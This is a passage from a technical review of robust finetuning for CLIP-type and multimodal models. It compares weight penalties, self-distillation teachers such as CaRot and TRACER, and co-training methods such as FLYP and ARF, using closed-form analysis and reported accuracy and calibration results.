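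Both methods beat several earlier ways of selecting weights, but neither comparison included WiSE-FT, the simplest alternative. Yang and colleagues trained only the last 12 layers of LLaVA and the last 6 of Qwen, so it is unclear how Curvature-Guided Mixing would perform when finetuning reaches the early layers. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, three other methods that merge weights after training were stable when finetuning covered up to about the last 16 layers but failed when it extended further, while freezing weights before training held up better.

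### Distance in weights and distance in behaviour

L2-SP raised CLIP's average accuracy under distribution shift on DomainNet by only 0.1 points. Distance in weights may be a poor proxy for behaviour, or the penalty may have been too weak to matter. The penalised model was within 0.2 points of direct finetuning on every kind of image, and Huang and colleagues selected models by accuracy on the finetuning distribution, which favours a small λ. DiGraP, which limits the same distance in another way, gained 1.4 points in the same test.

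There are better reasons to doubt that weight distance is a good proxy for how much a model's behaviour changes. Suppose a network computes v·max(0, wx) with v = w = 1. Changing the weights to w = 2 and v = 0.5 moves them a distance of 1.12 and leaves every output the same. Changing only v, from 1 to 1.2, moves them 0.2 and makes every nonzero output 20% larger. More generally, in Model-Dowser's formula, the effect of changing a weight depends on ‖J_i‖ and |h_j| as well as on the size of the change. In NVILA, training the lower-scoring half of the weights preserved eight more points of earlier ability than training a random half. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that weight change predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did.

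Staying closer to θ₀ does not always improve robustness either. WiSE-FT moves a model along the straight line from the pretrained weights to the finetuned weights, and α is the fraction of that distance covered. For the smaller CLIP model, mean accuracy under shift rose from 58.1% at θ₀ to 63.5% at α = 0.4, then fell to 53.8% at the finetuned weights. The best model had learned something from ImageNet that also helped with sketches and renditions, and a penalty strong enough to hold the weights at θ₀ would have prevented that.

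## Keeping features and outputs near the pretrained model

Distance in weights is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed, so another family of penalties compares what the models compute. Training runs each image through two networks: the student, which is the model being finetuned, and the teacher, which supplies a target. The loss adds a penalty D for the difference between them:

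L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · average over x of D(f_θ(x), f_teacher(x)).

D can be a squared distance between features or a KL divergence between output probabilities. Researchers call the method self-distillation when the teacher is an earlier or averaged copy of the student. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) applies such a penalty in function space, measuring the distance between the two models' outputs instead of their weights.

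The penalty can be computed on unlabelled inputs, but static self-distillation, CAR-FT, Lipsum-FT, CaRot and TRACER all compute it on the finetuning images. A student could therefore match its teacher on every training photograph and still differ from it on sketches.

### A frozen teacher

In static self-distillation, the teacher is the pretrained model and never changes. For a classifier, the student, which is the model being finetuned, is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the class names. Suppose the pretrained model gives a photograph of a lemon the probabilities 0.7 for lemon, 0.2 for orange and 0.1 for tennis ball. Training on the label alone pushes the probability of lemon towards 1. With a KL penalty and λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are halfway between the label and the teacher's, at 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The student learns the right answer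 but keeps the information that lemons look more like oranges than like tennis balls.

CAR-FT (context-aware robust finetuning) also uses the pretrained model as a teacher, but it matches predictions about an image's context instead of the object in it. Both the pretrained and finetuned models assign probabilities to a fixed set of captions describing contexts, and CAR-FT penalises the KL divergence between these probabilities.

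Lipsum-FT, the method of Nam and colleagues, replaces the fixed captions with random strings of tokens from CLIP's vocabulary. If g₁, …, g_M are the text embeddings of M random strings, and F_θ(x) and F₀(x) are the student's and the pretrained model's features for image x, the penalty is

(1/2M) Σₘ ( ⟨gₘ, F_θ(x)⟩ − ⟨gₘ, F₀(x)⟩ )².

The strings can be meaningless because they are only used to probe the link between images and text. If Δ is the change in the image's features, the penalty equals ½ΔᵀCΔ, where C is the average of gₘgₘᵀ. If text embeddings pointed equally in all directions, this would be an ordinary penalty on feature distance. In practice, the penalty is larger for changes that alter the image's similarity to text more, and zero for changes that don't affect its similarity to any text embedding.

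Nam and colleagues tested the two differences between CAR-FT and Lipsum-FT separately. They finetuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on DomainNet's photographs and measured accuracy on infographics. CAR-FT scored 43.3%. Replacing only the KL divergence with a squared error raised this to 44.5%, while replacing only the fixed captions with random text raised it to 45.8%. Making both changes gave 46.0%, so most of the gain came from the random text.

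Lipsum-FT averaged 59.1% accuracy across the four kinds of shifted image in DomainNet, compared with 54.7% for direct finetuning, 55.4% for L2-SP, 56.3% for static self-distillation and 56.7% for CAR-FT. Of these methods, only Lipsum-FT exceeded the pretrained model's 58.3%. A moving average of the weights reached 58.0%, so a penalty on outputs does not always beat a method that works on weights. Averaging a Lipsum-FT model's weights with the pretrained weights further improved its accuracy under shift.

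### CaRot's moving teacher

A frozen teacher keeps the student close to the pretrained model even where that model is wrong. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) introduces CaRot, a method that updates the teacher as the student learns. The teacher starts as a copy of the pretrained model. At each periodic update, its weights become α times their old values plus 1 − α times the student's. This is an exponential moving average (EMA), like the one Wortsman and colleagues tested. It is called exponential because each update multiplies the influence of the student's earlier weights by α.

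CaRot finetunes both of CLIP's encoders with a contrastive loss, using captions made from the class names. For each image, the teacher and the student each give a probability distribution over all the captions in the batch, and CaRot penalises the KL divergence between the two. It adds the same penalty for each caption's distribution over the batch's images. The student therefore has to preserve each image's similarity to the wrong captions as well as to the right one.

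CaRot also has a spectral term, ‖WᵀW − I‖², where W is the last matrix of the image encoder. The term is zero when the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1, and its purpose is to keep the image features varied in many directions. Oh and colleagues derived it from an upper bound on error under shift, whose main terms are

calibration error on the finetuning distribution + d/σ_min.

Here d is the number of features and σ_min is the smallest singular value of the covariance matrix of the standardised features. A small σ_min means the features barely vary in some direction.

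The bound gives no usable guarantee. Standardised features have covariance singular values that average 1, so σ_min is at most 1 and the second term is at least d. The error on the other side of the inequality cannot exceed 1, so the inequality holds for any model. The bound can still suggest quantities worth controlling, but experiments are needed to test whether controlling them helps.

In Oh and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the teacher helped much more than the spectral term. With the contrastive loss alone, a CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 59.4% on the five shifted test sets. Adding the spectral term gave 59.5%, adding the teacher gave 62.3%, and adding both gave 62.6%. With the usual classification loss instead, adding the teacher gave 60.7%, and adding both gave 60.1%.

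### Closed-form solutions for one layer

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues compared penalties on weights and features in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The image encoder is a single matrix W, which starts at its pretrained value W₀, and the text encoder is frozen. The columns of X are the finetuning images, and the columns of Y are targets computed from the captions. Each target points towards the image's own caption and away from the other captions in the batch. The task loss, ½‖WX − Y‖², adds a quadratic term to a linear version of the contrastive loss, which would otherwise have no minimum.

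Let P project onto the span of the training images, and let W* = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁺ be the smallest matrix that best fits the task, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. Gradient descent from W₀ then converges to these solutions:

| Method | Penalty | Final weights |
|---|---|---|
| Direct finetuning | None | W₀(I − P) + W* |
| L2-SP | (λ/2)‖W − W₀‖² | (YXᵀ + λW₀)(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹ |
| Static self-distillation | (λ/2)‖WX − W₀X‖² | W₀(I − P) + (λ/(1 + λ))W₀P + (1/(1 + λ))W* |

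Self-distillation, like direct finetuning, leaves the pretrained weights unchanged outside the span. Inside the span, it mixes the pretrained and finetuned weights in a fixed ratio set by λ, whereas direct finetuning replaces the pretrained weights completely.

The difference from L2-SP is easiest to see in a single direction. Let the pretrained weight be 1 and the task optimum 3, with λ = 1. Let s be the eigenvalue of XXᵀ for that direction, which is large if the training images vary a lot along it and zero if it lies outside their span. L2-SP gives a finetuned weight of (3s + λ)/(s + λ), and self-distillation gives (3 + λ)/(1 + λ) for any s above zero.

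| Data strength s | Direct finetuning | L2-SP | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.18 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

L2-SP's pull towards 1 is fixed, while the task gradient grows with s, so L2-SP gives little protection where the data are strong and a lot where they are weak. In self-distillation, the task loss and the penalty both depend on the training images, so s cancels out. Raising λ to 9 would bring L2-SP's result for the strong direction down to 2, but its result for the weak direction would then be 1.02, and the model would learn almost nothing in that direction.

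In the model analysed by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, L2-SP preserves directions outside the span exactly, as self-distillation does, because their derivation contains the term W₀(I − P) for every λ. The two methods differ only in how they treat directions inside the span. This contradicts the paper's description of L2-SP as blending old and new weights in all directions, with no clean separation between the inside and the outside of the span.

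The formulas also assume that training has converged, which takes a long time in weak directions. Under direct finetuning by gradient flow, the weight after time t is 3 − 2e^(−st). At t = 1 the weight has nearly reached 3 in the strong direction, but only 1.19 in the weak one. Self-distillation would have moved the weight in the weak direction to 1.18, so the two methods can hardly differ there after a short run.

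### Errors inside and outside the span

In this model, all the loss of old knowledge occurs inside the span of the finetuning data, whereas in Kumar and colleagues' feature distortion theory, the errors appear on inputs outside it. In both theories, the encoder changes only inside the span, but the head is modelled differently.

Suppose, for example, that the pretrained encoder has a weight of 1 for each of two directions, one inside the span and one outside it, and the head multiplies the result by 1. Finetuning has to raise the prediction for the input (1, 0) from 1 to 3. If the head is frozen, the inside weight rises to 3 and the prediction for (0, 1) stays at 1. If the head trains too, gradient flow raises both the head and the inside weight to √3, or about 1.73. The prediction for (1, 0) is again 3, but the prediction for (0, 1) rises to about 1.73, even though its feature has not changed.

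The theories also define damage differently. Kumar and colleagues assume that a single rule is correct on all inputs, so moving the inside prediction to 3 corrects an error. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues treat the old value of 1 as knowledge that finetuning overwrites. A real task can involve both kinds of damage, because when an input lies partly inside the span, a changing head can map its preserved components to the wrong output.

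The theory assumes a frozen text encoder, which amounts to a frozen head because CLIP's head consists of caption embeddings. CaRot and TRACER train both encoders, so the closed-form solutions do not describe these methods exactly, and the errors predicted by the feature distortion theory remain possible.

### Why an exponential average collapses onto the student

An EMA teacher soon retains little of the pretrained model. With α = 0.99, the pretrained weights make up about 0.004% of the average after 1,000 updates. The teacher then differs from the student mainly because the student's weights are still changing. If they change at a steady rate, the teacher trails the student by about α/(1 − α) updates, or 99 here. As the learning rate falls and the student changes more slowly, the gap closes and the penalty disappears, so the task loss alone drives the final updates.

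TRACER, the method of Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, uses a weighted moving average (WMA) over the student's whole history. The weight of each past state depends on its position in the planned run. For state k out of T, the position is τ = (k + 0.5)/(T + 1), and the weight is proportional to

1/√(τ(1 − τ)).

This curve is U-shaped, so the average gives more weight to the beginning and end of training than to the middle. The method updates the teacher with a running formula, so it does not have to store old copies of the model.

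In a run with five states, the averaging weights are 0.26, 0.17, 0.15, 0.17 and 0.26. If the student's weight in one direction takes the values 1, 2, 2.5, 2.8 and 3, the WMA teacher ends at 2.21. An EMA teacher with α = 0.5 ends at 2.70, much closer to the student's final value of 3.

Real runs are longer, so the pretrained weights make up less of the teacher's average. Ten passes through ImageNet take about 25,000 steps at the batch size of 512 used for the ViT-B/16. By the end, the pretrained weights make up only about 0.3% of the average, although the first tenth of the run makes up about 20%. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues prove that, if the student moves along a straight line without turning back, the final gap between teacher and student is at least the pretrained model's share of the average times the distance the student has travelled. For a run of this length, this guarantees a gap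 of only 0.3% of that distance, but the actual gap should be larger because the average also includes the student's earlier states.

The measurements support a lasting gap between the WMA teacher and its student. During training on ImageNet, the KL divergence between an EMA teacher and its student fell steadily, while the divergence for the WMA teacher stayed higher and more stable. CaRot's teacher collapsed almost immediately when it was updated at every step, which is why CaRot needs less frequent updates. TRACER's mean accuracy under distribution shift stayed between 64.0% and 64.2% whether the teacher was updated at every step or once per pass through the data.

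A second theorem complicates the case for the WMA teacher. Let E be the teacher's error relative to the task optimum inside the span. If the student solves its penalised problem fully in each round, its own error is λ/(1 + λ) times E, and E shrinks by a factor of

1 − ω/(1 + λ)

per round, where ω is the weight of the newest student in the average. In the example with a task optimum of 3 and λ = 1, the student first moves to 2, because the teacher is still at 1. Once the teacher reaches 2.5, the student is at 2.75, and in the long run both reach 3.

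Asadollahzadeh and colleagues present this as an advantage over static self-distillation, which stays at 2 and never fits the new task exactly. But direct finetuning also reaches 3 inside the span and keeps the pretrained weights outside it, so in the limit the moving teacher preserves nothing that direct finetuning would lose. The theorem also covers an EMA teacher, whose ω is constant. Any benefit of TRACER in this model must come from ending the run before the teacher catches up. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues accept that the lasting gap is an effect of finite training.

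### The coloured digits

The experiment with coloured digits compared these penalties in a small nonlinear network whose text encoder was frozen, as in the theory. Direct finetuning on the colour-based task reduced accuracy on the original digits from 96.8% to 59.0%. That accuracy fell by only 13.6 points with L2-SP, 1.8 with static self-distillation, and 0.1 with distillation from a moving-average teacher. All of these models learned the new task.

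The order matches the closed-form account. The coloured digits have the same shapes as the original ones, so the old and new inputs overlap heavily, and L2-SP protects least in this case. But the size of L2-SP's loss also depends on λ, so a stronger penalty might have reduced it. The convergence theorem describes a limit in which old knowledge inside the span is gone, so the moving teacher's near-perfect result must be due to the finite run, the nonlinear network or both.

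### Accuracy on ImageNet

The theory has a single penalty, but TRACER's full loss adds four distillation terms to the contrastive loss. The first matches the student's image and text embeddings to the teacher's. The second compares similarities within a batch, as CaRot does. The other two compare the student's embeddings of one modality with the teacher's embeddings of the other, for example student images with teacher captions. One of these trains the student to pick out the correct pairs, and the other trains it to reproduce the teacher's similarities.

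The table gives the percentage accuracy that Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report for a CLIP ViT-B/16 finetuned on ImageNet. The mean covers the four shifted datasets shown. FLYP finetunes with the contrastive loss from pretraining, Model Stock averages weights, and ARF stands for anchor-based robust finetuning.

| Method | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | Sketch | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
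| No finetuning | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 48.3 | 59.5 |
| Direct finetuning | 82.8 | 72.6 | 68.5 | 39.2 | 48.0 | 57.1 |
| L2-SP | 82.9 | 72.6 | 68.8 | 39.7 | 48.2 | 57.3 |
| LP-FT | 82.1 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 46.3 | 48.7 | 59.4 |
| Static self-distillation | 82.1 | 73.1 | 72.9 | 42.3 | 49.9 | 59.6 |
| FLYP | 82.7 | 72.8 | 71.3 | 48.5 | 49.9 | 60.6 |
| Model Stock | 84.1 | 74.8 | 71.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 | 62.4 |
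| ARF | 82.7 | 72.8 | 75.6 | 50.3 | 51.8 | 62.6 |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.3 | 73.6 | 75.9 | 49.9 | 51.4 | 62.7 |
| CAR-FT | 83.3 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 49.5 | 53.0 | 63.0 |
| CaRot | 83.2 | 74.1 | 77.7 | 51.6 | 52.7 | 64.0 |
| TRACER | 82.8 | 74.1 | 79.3 | 54.7 | 53.7 | 65.5 |

TRACER has the highest mean accuracy under distribution shift, with about the same ImageNet accuracy as direct finetuning. Only TRACER and CaRot match or exceed the pretrained model on all four shifted sets. Model Stock leads TRACER by 1.3 points on ImageNet itself, and TRACER is also not the best on ImageNet-V2, a close remake of ImageNet.

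TRACER has more distillation terms than static self-distillation, so its lead of 5.9 points cannot be attributed to its teacher alone, as Asadollahzadeh and colleagues do. The task loss probably differs too, because the results for direct finetuning and L2-SP agree to within rounding with those of Nam and colleagues, who trained with a classification loss. The static self-distillation results also agree on the shifted sets, though not on ImageNet. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, switching from a classification loss to a contrastive one raised the mean over five shifted sets by 1.9 points without any teacher.

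A fair test would keep TRACER's losses and change only the teacher. The nearest experiment to this varied the shape of the weighting curve. Weighting all past states equally gave a mean accuracy of 63.2% over five shifted test sets, and the U-shaped curve gave 64.1%. A more extreme U, with more weight on the two ends of the run, gave 64.2% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 82.8% to 81.9%. Changing the curve therefore changed mean accuracy under shift by only about a point, much less than 5.9 points. Accuracy under shift was higher when the early states had more weight, so a frozen teacher with all four distillation terms might also do well.

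Some of the other differences in the table are no larger than the disagreements between studies. CAR-FT's mean of 63.0% comes from its original paper, but Nam and colleagues got 59.4% when they ran it themselves, well below Lipsum-FT. Direct finetuning scored 39.2% on ImageNet-A in the tests of Nam and colleagues and 44.0% in those of Oh and colleagues. Oh and colleagues and Asadollahzadeh and colleagues each report 46.3% for LP-FT on ImageNet-A in one table and 49.3% in another.

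The comparison omits WiSE-FT. In Wortsman and colleagues' tests on the same type of CLIP model, WiSE-FT's best mean over five shifted sets was 63.5%. TRACER's mean over those five sets is 64.1%, which is lower than the 65.5% in the table because it includes ObjectNet. The difference of 0.6 points is only a rough guide because the studies used different finetuning recipes, but it is small given that TRACER makes training slower.

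TRACER took about 22 minutes per pass through ImageNet on one H100 GPU, compared with 16 for direct finetuning and 29 for CaRot. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues list these times beside accuracy in a table that understates TRACER's gain over direct finetuning. The table gives a gap of 7.0 points because it averages direct finetuning's accuracy over four test sets but TRACER's over five, which lowers TRACER's mean. On the same four sets, the gap is 8.4 points.

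The benefit also varies with the model. With the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, TRACER averaged 75.3% over the five shifted sets, compared with 74.1% for CaRot and 70.9% for the pretrained model, though CaRot was 0.7 points better on ImageNet. With a CLIP ResNet-50, TRACER, CaRot and plain contrastive finetuning all averaged 42.7%, little better than the pretrained model's 42.5%.

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues also compared the internal features of the finetuned and pretrained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet's validation images. Direct finetuning changed the deeper layers noticeably, but with TRACER, similarity to the pretrained features stayed above 0.97 in every layer (1 means unchanged). They interpret this as evidence that TRACER preserves knowledge outside the span of the finetuning data. But the images came from the finetuning distribution, so the result shows only that TRACER changes features little on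 familiar inputs. Repeating the comparison on sketches or renditions would test the claim better.

### Calibration

Self-distillation should make a model less overconfident, because the teacher's probabilities soften the labels, as in the lemon example. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) for the ViT-B/16. All figures except TRACER's come from Oh and colleagues.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean over five shifted sets |
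|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 0.057 | 0.074 |
| Direct finetuning | 0.088 | 0.219 |
| FLYP | 0.064 | 0.184 |
| LP-FT | 0.051 | 0.147 |
| Lipsum-FT | 0.038 | 0.091 |
| CaRot | 0.047 | 0.079 |
| TRACER | 0.045 | 0.073 |

Direct finetuning tripled the calibration error under shift, and CaRot and TRACER brought it back to about the pretrained level. CaRot's teacher accounts for nearly all of its improvement in calibration. Adding only the teacher to the contrastive loss reduced the calibration error under shift from 0.184 to 0.077, while adding only the spectral term reduced it to 0.180.

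A frozen teacher also improves calibration, more clearly than it improves accuracy. In Nam and colleagues' tests, static self-distillation reduced ECE from 0.034 to 0.007 on ImageNet, from 0.066 to 0.009 on renditions and from 0.159 to 0.083 on sketches. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, because Nam and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.019 on ImageNet for the pretrained model, a third of Oh and colleagues' value.

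The strength of the penalty, λ, affects accuracy and calibration differently. When Asadollahzadeh and colleagues raised λ from 0.1 to 1.5, TRACER's mean accuracy under shift rose from 61.9% to 64.1% and its calibration error under shift fell from 0.136 to 0.068. Raising λ further to 10 lowered accuracy under shift to 63.3% and ImageNet accuracy to 80.5%, but barely changed calibration under shift. Calibration on ImageNet was best at λ = 0.4, so choosing λ by that measure would give a weaker penalty than the one that works best under shift.

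TRACER's calibration advantage over CaRot is small and does not hold for every model. For the ResNet-50, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report a calibration error under distribution shift of 0.181 for TRACER and 0.211 for CaRot, but Oh and colleagues report 0.171 for CaRot. The 0.211 figure probably reflects a copying mistake, because the TRACER paper gives CaRot the same error, 0.3435, on both ImageNet-A and sketches.

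All these results concern CLIP-type classifiers. In a multimodal language model, developers would also have to decide which outputs to keep close to the teacher's, since a KL penalty on Janus-Pro's image outputs alone did not stop its text outputs from collapsing.

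## Training on other tasks at the same time

The penalties in TRACER and CaRot cover only the finetuning images. Multi-task training adds other data or objectives to the target task, so the gradient updates also reinforce abilities that the target task doesn't use. Robotics researchers call this co-training when they mix web data with robot demonstrations, and developers can add examples of refusing harmful requests in the same way.

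### The joint loss and the mixing ratio

The training loss is a weighted sum:

L = L_task + λ·L_other.

A developer can set λ directly or through the share of other data in the training set. If each training example comes from the other data with probability p, the expected loss is

(1 − p)L_task + pL_other = (1 − p)·[L_task + (p/(1 − p))·L_other].

Drawing a share p of the examples from the other data is therefore equivalent to setting λ = p/(1 − p) and multiplying the whole loss by 1 − p, which acts like a lower learning rate. A 10% share gives λ ≈ 0.11, an even split gives 1 and a 70% share gives 2.3. This holds when the loss averages over examples. If it averages over tokens, a dataset of long captions gets more weight than its share of examples, and a dataset of single-letter answers gets less.

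If the number of training steps is fixed, splitting the training examples evenly between the target task and other tasks halves the number of target-task examples the model sees. Keeping the number of target-task examples the same doubles the length of training.

### What the other data must cover

In the two-dimensional example, full finetuning on the input (1, 0) left the prediction for (0, 1) at 0.81, when the true value was 1.6. Suppose the developer adds (0, 1) to the training data with its correct label. The loss becomes

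(vb₁ − 1.2)² + λ(vb₂ − 1.6)²,

and training ends when both predictions are right. Under gradient flow, v² − b₁² − b₂² stays at its starting value of −1, so the head ends at v ≈ 1.25 and the features at b ≈ (0.96, 1.28). Both features have grown by 60%, and because they grew by the same factor, one head fits both inputs. Any λ above zero leads to the same end point.

Suppose the developer instead adds (2, 0), with its correct label of 2.4. Its squared error is 4(vb₁ − 1.2)², four times the error on the original example. Training follows the same path as before, but faster, and the prediction for (0, 1) still ends at 0.81.

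Extra data therefore help only if they differ from the finetuning data in the same way that deployment inputs will. For a multimodal model, the images, the requests or both can differ.

### FLYP

The smallest change is to replace the classification loss with CLIP's own contrastive loss, which requires no extra data. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) did this in *Finetune like you pretrain* and called the method FLYP. For each labelled image, FLYP picks a caption template at random and fills in the class name. It then trains both encoders on the batch as ordinary image-caption pairs. At test time, the finetuned model classifies images the same way zero-shot CLIP does.

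An apparent flaw in the method is that if a batch contains two photographs of lemons, the loss treats the caption of each as a wrong answer for the other. In a batch of 512 images from 1,000 equally common classes, about 40% of the images share a class with at least one other image in the batch. When Goyal and colleagues corrected for this overlap, accuracy fell.

"Finetune Like You Pretrain" (FLYP) finetuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 and tested it on seven shifted datasets: the five ImageNet sets, satellite images and wildlife camera photographs. On average, FLYP beat direct finetuning by 4.2 points under shift and 1.8 points in distribution, and it beat LP-FT by more than one point on each. On the wildlife photographs, a larger CLIP model trained with FLYP scored 2.7 points higher under shift than a model made by averaging more than 70 finetuned models.

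Goyal and colleagues could not explain these gains. Unlike direct finetuning, FLYP trains the text encoder and uses the structure of the captions, but a version that did both with a classification loss performed worse. They conclude that matching the pretraining loss matters for reasons that nobody understands well.

### Generated captions and retrieved pairs

FLYP's captions name only each image's class. Han, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Anchor-based Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language Models*, argue that this is why finetuning still reduces out-of-distribution robustness. A photograph of a church with a blue dome and one of a ruined chapel get the same caption, so training pulls their features together and discards the differences. Their method, ARF, adds two sources of richer text, which they call anchors.

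The first source is BLIP2, a model that writes captions for images. It describes each finetuning image once, for example as a man in a black shirt playing a violin. The second source is CC3M, a collection of captioned images from the web that resembles CLIP's pretraining data. For each finetuning image, ARF finds the CC3M caption whose embedding is closest to the image's embedding and takes that caption together with its own image. The loss is the sum of three contrastive terms with equal weights:

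L = L_class captions + L_generated captions + L_retrieved pairs.

Han and colleagues finetuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. They then tested it, without further training, on the five shifted sets and on ten other classification tasks, such as naming flowers, car models, textures and scenes. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted sets | Mean of ten other tasks |
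|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 68.3 | 58.4 | 66.6 |
| Direct finetuning | 81.3 | 54.6 | 35.7 |
| LP-FT | 81.7 | 59.6 | 51.0 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 59.4 | 48.6 |
| FLYP with retrieved pairs | 82.6 | 60.2 | 53.6 |
| FLYP with generated captions | 82.6 | 60.7 | 54.3 |
| ARF (both) | 82.7 | 61.3 | 55.6 |

Direct finetuning lowered the mean score by 3.8 points on shifted images of ImageNet's own classes and by 30.9 points on the ten other tasks. FLYP did no better than LP-FT on either measure, so its lead in the tests by Goyal and colleagues may depend on the satellite and wildlife images, which Han and colleagues left out.

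ARF's added text helped most where the damage was greatest, but the model's mean accuracy on the ten tasks was still 11 points below its pretrained level. Accuracy on everyday objects and scenes stayed within 1.4 points of the pretrained level, but it fell from 70.4% to 46.4% on flowers, from 65.6% to 44.7% on car models and from 54.1% to 35.8% on satellite images. This is roughly what the two-dimensional example suggests, since captions of ImageNet photographs and of web images chosen to resemble them mention plenty of common objects and scenes but probably few car models.

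Caption quality also mattered. BLIP, an older captioner, gave a mean of 54.0% on the ten tasks, against 55.6% for BLIP2. Having a language model rewrite BLIP2's captions in more varied words raised the mean to 56.5% but did not improve accuracy under shift. BLIP2 is a strong pretrained model, so part of the gain could come from knowledge CLIP learned from the captions rather than knowledge it retained.

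### The pretrained model's outputs on other images

Extra images can be labelled with captions or with the pretrained model's outputs. Ypsilantis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models*, finetuned image encoders for fine-grained retrieval, such as finding other photographs of the same product. They penalised the squared distance between the finetuned and pretrained models' embeddings of ImageNet photographs, rather than of the finetuning images. Training alternated between batches of ImageNet photographs and batches of the target data. Their full method also adds an L2-SP penalty on the weights.

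The table shows results for SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, after finetuning on photographs of online products. The first column measures how well the model ranks matching images of products, and the second gives the average of the same measure over five other image collections. The last column gives the percentage of queries for which the model ranks a correct match first when matching images with captions.

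| Method | Products | Other images | Images and captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 45.9 | 50.9 | 68.5 |
| Direct finetuning | 76.9 | 44.9 | 55.7 |
| L2-SP | 74.7 | 47.9 | 60.8 |
| WiSE-FT, even average | 65.4 | 50.8 | 66.8 |
| Embedding penalty on the finetuning images | 69.5 | 49.5 | 65.7 |
| Embedding penalty on ImageNet | 75.9 | 50.7 | 66.6 |
| Embedding penalty on ImageNet, with L2-SP | 75.8 | 50.8 | 67.5 |

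Moving the penalty from the finetuning images to ImageNet improved all three scores and raised the score on the target task by 6.4 points. A penalty on the finetuning images resists the changes that the task requires, so it stopped the weight short of the task optimum in the linear model of Asadollahzadeh and colleagues. A penalty on images that vary only in other directions would let the weight reach that optimum.

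Finetuning a deep network also changes its features for unrelated images. Here, direct finetuning lowered the score on other images by six points. The external penalty directly limits the changes to those features.

The full method largely preserved the model's ability to match images to captions, although finetuning used neither captions nor the text encoder. Keeping the embeddings of ImageNet images near their original values was enough to keep image embeddings aligned with the unchanged text encoder. Across two pretrained models and five finetuning datasets, direct finetuning lowered the caption-matching score by 3.0 to 35.6 points, while the full method lowered it by 0.4 to 4.8. On the target task, the full method scored between 2.5 points lower and 1.9 points higher than direct finetuning.

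The tests somewhat favour the ImageNet penalty, because ImageNet is one of the five collections in the "other images" column and because Ypsilantis and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty partly by performance on held-out ImageNet photographs. The caption-matching tests do not have this problem, and the external penalty also scored higher on them, though only by 0.9 points.

### Related or unrelated data, substitutes and compute

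Han and colleagues retrieved images that resemble the finetuning data, while Ypsilantis and colleagues used unrelated images and say that related data are harmful in their setting. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because it compared ImageNet with the finetuning images themselves and never tried related images from another source. Han and colleagues compared adding retrieved image-caption pairs with adding none, but not with adding random pairs from CC3M. Both results could be right for their own loss, since the two methods use different kinds of supervision. A penalty that holds embeddings in place conflicts with the task more when the images are similar, whereas a caption of a similar image can agree with the task and add detail to it.

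Developers often need a substitute for pretraining data they cannot get. CC3M served this purpose for CLIP. Ypsilantis and colleagues also tried replacing ImageNet with a similarly sized subset of LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images. Their overall score, which averages performance on the target task and elsewhere, was 67.5 with ImageNet, 65.5 with LAION and 63.6 with direct finetuning. ImageNet scored higher than LAION even though web images might be expected to substitute better for web pretraining data. However, ImageNet photographs were again used to help choose the penalty strengths and made up part of the test, so the two-point difference is weak evidence about which collection is better in general.

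The extra compute depends on the design. FLYP only needs to train the text encoder too. ARF processes a second image and two more captions for each finetuning image, on top of one pass to write the captions and one to search CC3M. A penalty for moving away from a frozen teacher normally requires running the teacher at every step, but Ypsilantis and colleagues computed its embeddings for ImageNet once, before training. This would not be possible in CaRot and TRACER, whose teachers change during training.

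### General instructions for multimodal language models

The data used to finetune a multimodal language model can be narrow in its questions as well as its images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of narrowness in *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*. They finetuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on ImageNet photographs, always asking which of four classes the image belonged to, and then tested it on familiar and unfamiliar images, with familiar and unfamiliar questions.

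A low learning rate was almost enough to preserve accuracy on unfamiliar images. Training the language model's weights with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ lowered accuracy on two general collections of questions and images by 33.6 points. A rate of 10⁻⁶ lowered it by only 1.5 points, and accuracy on the ImageNet questions was almost the same (91.4% against 91.6%). LoRA gave a similar result, with a loss of 3.0 points.

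Even with the low learning rate, finetuning made the model worse at new questions about familiar images. ImageWikiQA tests facts about the object in an ImageNet photograph, such as an animal's habitat, and accuracy on it fell from about 53% to 43%. To find out why, Li and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each question with the object's name, which was also wrong. The finetuned model's accuracy fell from 43% to 5.6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, while the pretrained model's fell from 53% to 42%. The finetuned model was choosing the object's name regardless of the question. Its answers were still in the right format, a single letter, unlike the failures that Zhu and colleagues found after training on counting.

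Li and colleagues then mixed in other data, in equal amounts with the ImageNet questions. They tried three datasets:

- Flowers102 has new images but the same kind of question, and it barely improved accuracy on ImageWikiQA.
- OCR-VQA asks about text in images, and it helped more.
- LLaVA-665K is a broad collection of instructions about images, and it helped most.

The comparison closely parallels the two-dimensional example. The training data lacked varied questions, so adding more classification questions helped little, even though the photographs were new. The data that helped did not need to show ImageNet objects.

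Li and colleagues also varied the share of LLaVA-665K in the training data from zero to 70%. At 50%, accuracy on the ImageNet questions stayed within about a point of that from training on ImageNet alone, and accuracy on ImageWikiQA was much higher. Raising the share to 70% brought no further improvement. Half the training set is a considerable addition, though they describe the remedy as a small amount of general data.

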